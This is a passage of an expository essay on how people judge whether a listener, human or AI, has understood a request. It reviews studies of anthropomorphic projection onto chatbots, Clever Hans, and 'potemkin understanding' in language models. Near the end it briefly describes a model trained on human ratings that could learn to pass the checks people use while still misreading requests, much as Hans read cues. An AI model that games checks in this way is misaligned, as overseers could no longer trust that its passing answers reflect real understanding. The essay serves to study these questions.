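Novices did nearly as well as experts when they could find the missing information themselves. In a task where they had to fetch an object from another room, they could learn the rooms' names by walking into them, and the remaining gap wasn't significant. Ekpo and colleagues warn that the tasks also differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to focus a request on what the listener can't find out alone. For example, a new colleague can open a scan and see that it is a signed contract, but can't learn what "B" means from anything in the folder.

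Ekpo and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate study in which three language models wrote the requests. Human experts succeeded with 73.9% of these requests and human novices with 57.5%.

### Misreading in both directions

Psychologists long explained communication problems between autistic and non-autistic people by saying that autistic people have difficulty working out what others think. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) that the difficulty runs both ways, which he called the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, but others tend to treat the non-autistic reading as correct because it is the majority's.

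Experimental evidence indicates that non-autistic people do misread autistic people. In *Interaction Takes Two* (2016), Edey, Cook and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to move triangles to act out interactions, such as one triangle coaxing another. Non-autistic viewers identified the intended interaction less accurately when an autistic person had made the animation.

It is less clear whether being alike helps people pass on information. In *Autistic Peer-to-Peer Information Transfer Is Highly Effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues had people retell a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains kept as many details as all-non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost more. But the study had only nine chains, and a later study of 311 people by Crompton and other colleagues, *Information Transfer Within and Between Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (2025), found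 no such disadvantage for mixed chains. The 2020 result only weakly supports the idea that people need to be alike to understand each other.

Milton's argument matters for attribution whichever result holds up, because a misunderstanding between two people doesn't by itself show which of them lacks an ability. A speaker who finds a listener's response bizarre may have misjudged the listener.

### Do the errors count against simulation?

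Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, argues that people's mistakes about other minds show that they are using a theory. She compares these mistakes with ones people make in physics. When asked where an inner tube will land after leaving a spiral waterslide, many people draw a path that keeps curving, because they have a mistaken theory of motion. Someone who used a scale model of the slide might also make mistakes, but these would be scattered evenly around the right answer. Saxe concludes that if people consistently misjudge other minds in one direction, they are probably applying a mistaken theory rather than running a model.

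Defenders of simulation reply that even a good model gives wrong results if it is given the wrong inputs. If the speaker's own knowledge leaks into the simulation, the mistakes will consistently lean towards what the speaker knows. Saxe accepts this explanation for the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to credit others with what they themselves know, and it fits Newton's tappers well.

But people sometimes mistakenly attribute to others a view that differs from their own. In an experiment by Ruffman that Saxe describes, a child and an adult saw someone move a bead from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child knew that the bead was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, most children said red. A child who simulated the adult correctly would have said that the adult didn't know, and a child who failed to set aside their own knowledge would have said green.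 Saxe thinks the children were applying a mistaken rule, that someone who doesn't know something will get it wrong.

Adults make such mistakes too. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often each was responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. On average, people claimed as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones, yet they expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. They would have been right if they had assumed their spouse was as even-handed as they were. Instead, they seem to have applied a cynical general belief about how people assign blame.

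These cases are good evidence against the view that people use only simulation, which is the main view Saxe disputes. She allows that people may combine the two methods, using a theory to decide what to imagine and what to adjust.

The studies of overconfident speakers are harder to classify. Leaked knowledge would explain why speakers thought their meaning was obvious. But in Keysar and Henly's study, the 37 people who heard recordings also knew the intended meaning, and they estimated that listeners had understood only 56% of the time. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes it hard to notice how unclear one is being. Leaked knowledge also can't explain why the listeners in Lau and colleagues' study were even more overconfident than the speakers, since nobody had told the listeners the intended meaning. People may be overconfident partly because they believe communication usually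 works, and they seldom have reason to revise that belief if they never learn of their failures.

### Likeness or repair

None of these studies varied both how alike people were and whether they could correct misunderstandings, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes. The evidence suggests that likeness often gives a speaker a good first guess, as with the married couples, but that the speaker needs information from the listener to find out when the guess is wrong. Someone who has mostly dealt with people who could ask questions may therefore credit their own insight for successes that came partly from those questions.

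Conversation doesn't guarantee that people notice their mistakes, either. Lau and colleagues point out that researchers who study how people repair misunderstandings rarely check whether the listener ends up with the right meaning. In their own experiment, when Chinese speakers and listeners both thought the listener had understood, they were wrong 48% of the time, and neither would have had a reason to ask. They also describe a 2010 study by Chang and colleagues of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern failed to pick out the information the departing intern thought most important, though the interns considered the handovers high quality.

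Even a reply that seems to confirm understanding can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok who was booking a ticket by phone. The travel agent asked for his first initial and last name, and he said "Y". She heard this as "why" and explained that she needed it for the reservation. He told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname. The ticket she sent was for a Y. Bass, apparently because she had heard the last two letters as "OK".

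## Do people judge machines and animals by likeness to themselves?

People tend to project their own thoughts onto others who seem like them and to use stereotypes to judge those who don't. A dog or a software agent seems less like the speaker than a colleague does, so we might expect the speaker to project less onto it. But speakers usually know less about dogs and agents than about colleagues, and may have little to judge by except what a person would do.

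### Falling back on what we know about people

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed an account of when people see non-humans as like themselves. People know what it is like to be a person but not what it is like to be a dog, so knowledge of themselves and other people comes to mind first. They correct it only if they know something about the non-human and make the effort to use it. Epley and colleagues expect people to rely more on what they know about humans when they badly want to predict or explain something, and when they are lonely. An agent that deletes a strange selection of files should prompt more guesses about its motives than one that works as expected. An engineer who builds such agents can use other knowledge to correct those guesses.

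Simulation theorists describe much the same sequence, in which people start from themselves and then adjust. But Epley and colleagues treat knowledge of oneself and knowledge of people in general as one starting point. Their account therefore covers both a speaker who imagines being the agent and one who applies a theory of office workers to the agent.

In an early study, *Attribution of Cognitive States to Animals* (1993), Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli asked people how similar various animals were to themselves and what mental abilities the animals had. People generally credited the more similar animals with more ability, and put apes and monkeys well above fish and insects. Dogs and cats scored higher than their biological distance from us would suggest. Eddy and colleagues proposed that physical likeness and emotional attachment both lead people to see animals as having minds like ours. If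 so, an owner may credit a dog with understanding "fetch the other one" partly because the owner is attached to the dog.

These ratings don't show whether people judge ability by likeness, because someone who has watched a dog solve problems may then come to see it as more like a person. The ratings are also general, so they don't measure what people expect an animal to do when it hears a particular request. Economists have come closer to measuring such expectations for AI.

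### Predicting what an AI will choose

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people in the United States make choices in nine economic problems for small amounts of real money. They decided, for example, how many of 100 tokens to bet, how many to give to a stranger, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had been told to choose for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%.

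The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Participants saw its instructions, which stated that the user was busy but not whether the user was generous or cautious. The AI had to fill in that detail itself, much as an agent must when a speaker says "old" without explaining it. The experiment measured how people expected the AI to fill in the detail, not whether they thought it had understood.

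He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with this formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × human average + r × (AI's actual choice − human average)

The number ρ (rho) measures self-projection, from 0, where a person's own choice has no effect on their prediction, to 1, where it completely replaces the human average. The number r measures how far people allow for the ways the AI differs from people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. Someone with correct beliefs would have a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

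Suppose a folder contains 100 doubtful files. The speaker would keep 80, people on average would keep 50, and the agent will keep 70. With a ρ of 0.4 and an r of 0.25, the speaker's prediction is:

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.25 × (70 − 50) = 32 + 30 + 5 = 67

This prediction is only three files off, but that is luck, because the speaker and the agent both happen to keep more files than most people would. By the same formula, a speaker who would keep 20 files would predict 43, which is 27 too few. The average prediction across all speakers would be 55. We can therefore infer little from one accurate prediction about how the person reached it.

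### How much people projected

To estimate r, He and colleagues compared how far the average prediction was from the AI's choice and from people's average choice. Their estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 across the nine problems, so the predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. Participants gave a stranger 27 of their 100 tokens on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. In the prisoner's dilemma, 57% of people cooperated and participants expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so about 10% of the time.

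In one problem, the estimate overstates how well participants adjusted. People bet 32 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them, GPT-4o bet 12, and the average prediction was 36, so the participants had adjusted in the wrong direction. The measure still gives an r of 0.15 because it uses only distances. Solving the formula for r gives about −0.22.

The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in one of the giving problems, and most were around 0.4. In the simplest giving problem, if one person gave ten more tokens than another, they also expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. People choose somewhat erratically, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. When He and colleagues corrected for this in the six problems where they could, the estimates rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

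To check whether participants were simply repeating their own earlier answers, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, giving away part of 200 tokens, that participants saw only when predicting the AI. Participants' own generosity in the other giving problems still accounted for 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while their willingness to gamble accounted for less than 4%. This difference also counts against the idea that some people just enter high numbers everywhere, since they would have entered high numbers when betting too.

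None of this shows that people's own choices caused their predictions. In a game, someone may cooperate because they expect the other players to cooperate. Giving tokens to a stranger doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so the giving problems are better evidence, but something else could still cause both the choice and the prediction. Testing this would require changing people's own views and checking whether their predictions changed too. Epley and other colleagues did this with a different non-human agent in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric than estimates of other people's beliefs* (2009). When they shifted religious people's opinions on a moral question, the participants' estimates of God's opinion also shifted, while their estimates of other people's opinions did so less consistently.

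### People and machines compared

He and colleagues later asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices instead of the AI's. Across the problems, the ratio of ρ for the AI to ρ for people ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 and averaged 0.87, so participants relied on their own choices almost as much when predicting a machine as when predicting other people. We would expect a much larger difference if people projected only onto those who seemed like them.

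Average predictions about people were also far more accurate. Participants in the second experiment gave a stranger 20 of 100 tokens on average and expected others to give 24. The ratio of 0.87 is only approximate because the second group took part eight months after the first, was seven years older on average and gave away less.

He and colleagues found no clear evidence that people who use AI often project less onto it, even though they have had more chances to see how it differs from them. Among people who used AI at least two days a week, ρ was 0.06 lower, which could easily be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a reduction of 0.16, a substantial part of a typical ρ of 0.4, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect of experience. Paying subscribers projected about as much as everyone else, and people who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those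 who hadn't. None of these groups predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

People may not learn this from ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice sees one answer to their own question and rarely finds out what answer a person with different tastes would get.

### Handing over a decision

He and colleagues also modeled how such projection would affect decisions about when to use an AI. In their theoretical model, a person can examine the details of a decision, which takes effort, make their usual choice without examining them, or leave the decision to the AI. The loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what the person would have wanted.

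Suppose that the usual choice gives an average loss of 1, that r is 0.5 and that everyone has the same preferences. An AI whose choices are always 2.1 away from what people want will seem to be only 1.05 away. People expect a loss of about 1.10 from using it, so they don't. If developers then improve the AI until it is 1.9 away, it will seem to be 0.95 away. People now expect a loss of about 0.90, and they start leaving decisions to the AI whenever looking into the details would be a greater loss than that. Their real loss from those decisions is 3.61, so the improvement has made them worse off by leading them to rely on the AI.

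Self-projection has a similar effect on people with unusual tastes. If an AI always does what suits the average person and ρ is 0.4, someone whose preferences are 1.6 away from the average expects the AI to miss by 0.96 and lets it decide, at a real loss of 2.56. Someone 1.7 away expects it to miss by 1.02, doesn't use it, and loses at most 1. A speaker with slightly odd ideas about filing is therefore at more risk than one who knows that nobody else files that way. These results come from the model, as participants in the experiment never had to decide whether to rely on the AI.

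### What is hard for a machine

Anthropomorphic projection can also affect which tasks people expect a machine to manage. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

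Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right but only 65% of the hardest. For a person, they expected about 85% and 30%. As problems got harder for humans, expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as expectations of people. Participants may have thought of ChatGPT as something like a very good mathematician, since the most optimistic tenth of those judging people also expected only a shallow decline. The difference in steepness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT half as much.

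Participants then saw how the same person or ChatGPT had done on one other problem. Success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. Similarly, a teacher wouldn't expect a pupil who can't do a simple subtraction to solve an equation. In the case of the folder, this means that a speaker will lose more confidence in an agent that overlooks a file called "SIGNED CONTRACT" than in one that misjudges an obscure clause, even if both tasks are equally hard for the agent.

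Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to project less onto a machine that seemed less human. They presented an AI to 59 people as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They described it to another 58 people as a "black box", in wording that avoided any reference to a person. Everyone could assign problems to the AI or to a human. Humans did better on the grade-school problems, by 78% to 66%, and the AI did better on the high-school problems, by 66% to 23%, so the best policy was to assign grade-school problems to the human and high-school problems to the AI.

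After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of those who had worked with Morgan chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. In an earlier, larger sample, participants also over-used the black box less, but they did not choose the best policy more often. Many of them had misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. The black-box wording also lowered participants' general expectations of the AI. Its effect on over-use remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

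### Misreadings a person might make

The field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux is closer to the question of whether a listener has understood. They used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, which finds the prepared question closest to the user's and gives its answer. People have checked all the answers, so Dewey typically fails by giving good advice about something the user didn't ask about.

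Dreyfuss and Raux collected five pairs of real exchanges in which a user's question got an unhelpful answer. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but had given very different estimates of the chance that a reasonable human would make each misunderstanding. For example, one user asked which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to put the seat doesn't help, but a hurried person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as unhelpful and much stranger.

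They then showed five exchanges to each of 905 current or expecting parents. Everyone saw the same three good answers, followed by two useless ones. Both mistakes were the more reasonable kind for 451 parents and the less reasonable kind for the other 454. All the parents lost confidence in Dewey after the mistakes, but the estimated chance that it would answer a random question correctly fell 80% further among those who saw the less reasonable ones. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the stronger evidence.

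The parents seem to have judged how well the chatbot understood a question by asking how a person could have given that answer. Dewey gave the baby-food answer because it was the closest match by its own measure of similarity between texts, which differs from ours. The experiment doesn't show whether each parent imagined making the mistake or just knew that people don't confuse car seats with food.

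### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people conclude from a single answer, using a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 sets, on subjects such as law, chemistry and moral philosophy.

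For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't affect what they expected on arithmetic. When people did generalise, they followed regular patterns, and a small language model trained on their judgements could predict fairly well which pairs would change their estimates. It predicted that a wrong answer was more likely to do so than a right one. People lose confidence in a model on harder questions when it fails an easy one, but gain little confidence when it gets the easy one right.

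Many of these inferences would be sensible if the model were a person. Participants who saw the model Llama-2 work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a simple arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Others saw it keep track of which footballer was playing where and expected it to answer an almost identical question about another player, which it also got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people extend their judgement from one subject to another when they think both depend on the same ability, as with mathematics and physics.

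Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well their answers matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. GPT-4 ranked first for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but last for a user who required 99% confidence. People saw GPT-4 do well and concluded too readily that it would also get other questions right. However, the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and Vafa and colleagues calculated them from predicted beliefs rather than the beliefs of people who had used each model. The result is therefore better evidence that people can overestimate strong models than it is for the exact ranking.

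### How people phrase requests to machines

The way people word a request also indicates what they expect the listener to work out. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little experience of writing instructions for language models try to improve a recipe chatbot that ran on GPT-3, an early language model. Participants tended to write as they would to a person. They were polite, expected one clear instruction to be enough, and were reluctant to give examples of the replies they wanted, although examples often work well with such models. When an instruction failed once, some concluded that the chatbot couldn't do that kind of thing at all. Ten people are too few to show how common this is, but it is what we would expect if people fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about people.

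Speakers adjust to a machine when they expect it to have a particular difficulty. In *Predicting hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution* (1998), Oviatt, MacEachern and Levow reported that after a computer appeared to mishear people, they repeated themselves more slowly, with more pauses and clearer pronunciation. People make similar changes for a listener who is hard of hearing, so the speakers in the study may have been treating the computer as that kind of listener.

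In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (2011), Branigan and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a partner affect the words they choose. Participants took turns naming pictures with an unseen partner. When the partner had used an unusual name for an object, participants were more likely to use that name themselves if they believed the partner was a computer rather than a person, and more so if the computer seemed basic than if it seemed advanced. The partner's words always came from a script, so only the participants' beliefs differed. Participants apparently chose words they knew were in the computer's vocabulary, which they would have had no reason to do if they had simply assumed it was like them.

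Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, used a similar deception with 27 computer science students. Each had one text-based lesson with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, but the same researcher wrote the replies in both. In interviews, some students said they had been more casual with the human and more explicit with the AI because they expected the two to differ in how well they would understand questions. Among the survey questions on whether the tutor had supported the students' independence, the one about feeling understood showed the largest difference in the human's favour. But the overall scores didn't differ significantly after Vu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, and the researcher knew which tutor they were playing for the first ten students.

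Two students in the same study excused a tutor's mistake, each relying on a general belief about the kind of tutor they thought they had. One, who thought the tutor was an AI, said that AI doesn't remember much. The other, who thought the tutor was human, said that humans make mistakes.

These findings are consistent with the behavior of the ten people who wrote to a chatbot as if to a person. People seem to adjust for the differences they have heard of or noticed, such as poor hearing, a small vocabulary or a weak memory, and otherwise imagine the listener as human. A speaker might therefore spell out every file type for the agent but not think to tell it that a contract matters.

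### Old models and newer ones

Developers have since replaced all the language models in these experiments with more capable ones. GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4o from 2024. Current models may no longer make the mistakes that people didn't expect. The Llama-2 example, for instance, is not evidence that current models can't do arithmetic.

The size of people's error depended on which model they were predicting, even among models of the same period. He and colleagues also gave their problems to three other models. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave a stranger 49, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The participants, who didn't know which model they were predicting, expected 32, which was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini but badly wrong for both Gemini models. He and colleagues accept that newer models may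 come closer to what people expect. If so, this kind of error would shrink even if people learned nothing about AI.

They expect self-projection to last longer because people with different tastes can't all be right if each expects the same AI answer to match their own choice, however good the AI is. An AI with information about each user's preferences could match more of their expectations. But users may still project anything they haven't told it, such as a decision made that morning to keep all the photographs.

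Dreyfuss and Raux cite 2024 research finding that AI agents still struggled with some tasks people find easy and managed some that people find hard. This mismatch in difficulty was therefore not unique to GPT-3.5, though we can't use the pattern they measured in that model to identify where the mismatches lie in 2026 models.

### Simulation or a similarity assumption?

Most of these results fit more than one account. A participant who expects an AI to be as generous as they are might have imagined being the AI, or might have worked out what they would give themselves and assumed the AI would do the same. The 200-token problem rules out copying a remembered answer, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, because both involve working out a new answer.

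The same results are harder to explain if people use only a theory of how AI behaves, because generous and selfish participants would need to hold different theories, each matching their own character. But the mathematics results don't show that participants used themselves as a model. Participants had to try each problem before predicting ChatGPT's answer, so they might have relied on how hard they found it, or they might have known that most people find algebra harder than addition. A direct test would compare different people's predictions for the same problems, to see whether those who are unusually bad at fractions expect ChatGPT to do worse on them than others do.

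In the studies of wording, people changed what they said according to what they believed about the listener, which is evidence that they weren't only assuming the listener was like them. But they could have chosen their words either by imagining a listener with a small vocabulary or by applying the rule that computers need simple words.

An experiment must make a person's own current response differ from the response they would have in the listener's position to separate the accounts. Suppose participants clear a practice folder and then learn from a briefing that drafts marked "B" are live and that the legal department keeps copies of all signed papers. They clear a second folder with this in mind. Finally, they predict how many files an agent will delete from a third folder, and they know that the agent has received the same request but not the briefing.

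The briefing would affect people differently. Anna used to delete drafts freely, so she now deletes fewer files, 10 instead of 30. Ben used to keep anything with a signature, so he now deletes more, 60 instead of 40. The accounts then lead to different predictions (the numbers are invented):

| How the participant predicts the agent | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that it will respond as they do now | 10 | 60 |
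| Simulates having the request without the briefing | 30 | 40 |
| Starts from their own response and adds 10, on the rule that uninformed agents delete more | 20 | 70 |
| Uses only general beliefs about agents, which Anna and Ben share | 35 | 35 |

The third folder should contain different kinds of file from the first, so that participants can't just recall what they did before the briefing. People who simulate may also fail to set the briefing aside completely. Anna might then predict 20, as she would by applying the rule, but Ben would predict about 50, whereas the rule would have taken him to 70. Researchers could run the same test with a new colleague in place of the agent, and with participants who have used such agents for years, to see whether people change their method or only the size of their corrections.

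## Where the similarity assumption fails for listeners unlike us

A speaker who has worked with an agent for a while can judge it by its past behavior as well as by a general expectation that it will respond as a person would. The agent may have handled every file so far exactly as the speaker wanted, but whether that justifies trusting it with other files depends on how it got those right. In the early twentieth century, observers of a horse badly misjudged how it was getting things right.

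### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds came to a courtyard in Berlin to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his right forefoot. He also seemed to read, spell and know the calendar. Some people suspected secret signals, but Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no tricks.

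In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) describes how he tested the horse Hans, first by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When Pfungst held up number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials if only Hans could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing both numbers, Hans got 29 right.

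Pfungst then varied what Hans could see. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. Pfungst noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, to look at the horse's foot, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. To confirm this, Pfungst made the movements deliberately. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

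The observers' reasoning would have been sound for a child. A child who has had years of lessons and gives strangers the right answers to new sums, without prompting, can almost certainly add. The commission had looked for the obvious other explanations, such as copying or coaching. Nobody would expect a child to learn only to watch for a tiny movement of the teacher's head after years of arithmetic lessons.

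Even the horse's mistakes looked human. If the questioner's head moved a little late, Hans gave one tap too many, as if he had miscounted. Sometimes he began an extra tap and drew his foot back, as if he had just remembered the right answer. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the investigation, recalls in his introduction to Pfungst's book that educators were inclined to believe in Hans because von Osten had taught him systematically. They knew how such teaching helps children and assumed it had helped the horse in the same way.

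A speaker can use Pfungst's first test by having someone who doesn't know which files matter give the agent its instructions. Someone who knows might reveal the answer, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" only when the agent is about to delete the contract.

### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short test is usually enough to tell whether a person understands a concept. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few of them. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question about the middle line will reveal the mistake. An examiner who knows the usual misunderstandings can choose a few questions that catch them all.

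The framework represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f*, which assigns 1 to everything that counts as a valid example and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. *H* is the set of interpretations that people might have, including the mistaken ones. A set of questions *S* is a keystone set if, for every *f* in *H*:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

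and no question in *S* is superfluous. In other words, any person who gets these questions right has understood the concept.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*. A language model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still have an interpretation that differs from *f*\* elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

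Suppose the speaker wants to check what a listener takes "Clear the old files out of this folder" to mean, and that people who misread it do so in one of three ways. The speaker tests the listener on two files, a signed contract that is three years old but still in force and last month's price list, marked "replaced". The last column shows a file the speaker doesn't test, a current lease containing the sentence "The previous lease is replaced."

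| What the listener deletes | Check 1: contract | Check 2: price list | Unchecked: lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever nobody needs any more (correct) | keeps | deletes | keeps |
| Anything more than two years old | deletes | keeps | keeps |
| Early drafts only | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Everything now in the folder | deletes | deletes | deletes |
| Any file containing the word "replaced" | keeps | deletes | deletes |

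Each of the three human misreadings fails at least one check, so a colleague who passes both checks has read the request correctly. An agent that searches for the word "replaced" also passes both, but then it deletes the lease. Kripke's "quus" is a similarly odd reading of "plus", and we can safely ignore it in people because nobody adds that way.

The checks are still useful when odd readings are possible. Suppose the speaker starts out 70% sure that the colleague has the right reading, and assigns 29% to the three human misreadings combined and 1% to odd readings that would pass both checks. If she passes, the speaker can rule out the human misreadings and should be about 99% sure (0.70/0.71) that she has the right reading. Suppose the speaker also starts out 70% sure that the agent has the right reading, but assigns 10% to the human misreadings and 20% to the odd ones. If the agent passes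 the same checks, the speaker should be only about 78% sure (0.70/0.90). The speaker can't estimate how likely the odd readings are by imagining how they would interpret the request themselves.

### Testing for potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked for a definition, on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

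In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that these words don't rhyme.

For concepts the models had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to make 1 stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

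A more serious weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks as the models. They offer examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so without a human score we can't tell how many of the errors are peculiar to models. Mancoridis and colleagues did answer the objection that a definition is too easy a test. When they also required a model to recognise several examples correctly, its performance on ten further questions improved only modestly.

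The second procedure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* is automatic. After a model correctly answers a question from a standard test, it writes five related questions, answers them and later grades its own answers. If it marks one of its answers wrong, either the answer or the grade is wrong. This gives a lower bound on the errors, because the model may also approve wrong answers. Across nine models the rate was 0.62, which is again double the actual share of disagreements, about 31%.

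These disagreements show that the model made a mistake, but not that it was a mistake people wouldn't make. In one example, Claude wrote a question that many people would hesitate over, about how two people are related if their great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but did not agree with this answer when grading it.

In a simpler test of consistency, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it. GPT-4o's classification contradicted what it had set out to produce about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini. But o3-mini rejected about a third of its own answers in the grading test, so a model can classify its own examples consistently and still be unreliable in applying the concept.

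All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may fail at different rates. Some later research finds a similar gap in other abilities, and signs that it is narrowing. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models could act on what they or others knew. Models older than GPT-5 failed every task when they answered without reasoning first, although such models had reportedly matched people on classic questions about false beliefs. The human participants succeeded at every task, and so did some models that reasoned before answering. Success on the classic questions therefore seems to have been a good sign of related abilities in people but not in the older models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that, in much newer models, the ability to calculate doesn't always go with the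 ability to reject flawed cases.

### Likeness from human writing

A defender of the similarity assumption can reply that a language model is much less alien than a horse, because training may make it resemble people, much as similar bodies and upbringings make people resemble each other. Human writing reflects how people sort things and the mistakes they make, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a good deal of both. Developers also correct the model using people's ratings of its answers, which should reduce answers that strike people as bizarre. The agent could then still interpret a request oddly, but it would be unlikely to, as the colleague is.

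Some of models' mistakes support this reply. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe research in which models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its content was implausible. One such argument concluded that "Some apples are institutions" from "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions". People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. Even *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) accepts that some research has found models' answers to match people's across a variety of experiments, but it argues that the match will fail in situations too far from the training data.

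Human writing has gaps, however. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained on text learn from the "linguistic traces" of what people do. Office workers learn which files to keep by handling them and getting into trouble over them. Few write down that they kept a signed contract, because it is too obvious to mention.

Raters can judge only the answers they see, and they tend to ask a model what they would ask a person. Training on their ratings could therefore make the model very good at the questions people use to check understanding, while it still interprets other requests in odd ways. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans received bread or carrots for correct answers, and he could earn them by watching the questioner's head instead of doing arithmetic.

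### Learning from the same examples

One way to test how similar people and models are is to teach both the same thing and compare what they do with it. Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* used an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Learners saw only statements about neighbours in the ranking, with the two names always in the same order. They then had to judge statements that followed from these, with the names reversed or with people further apart in the ranking.

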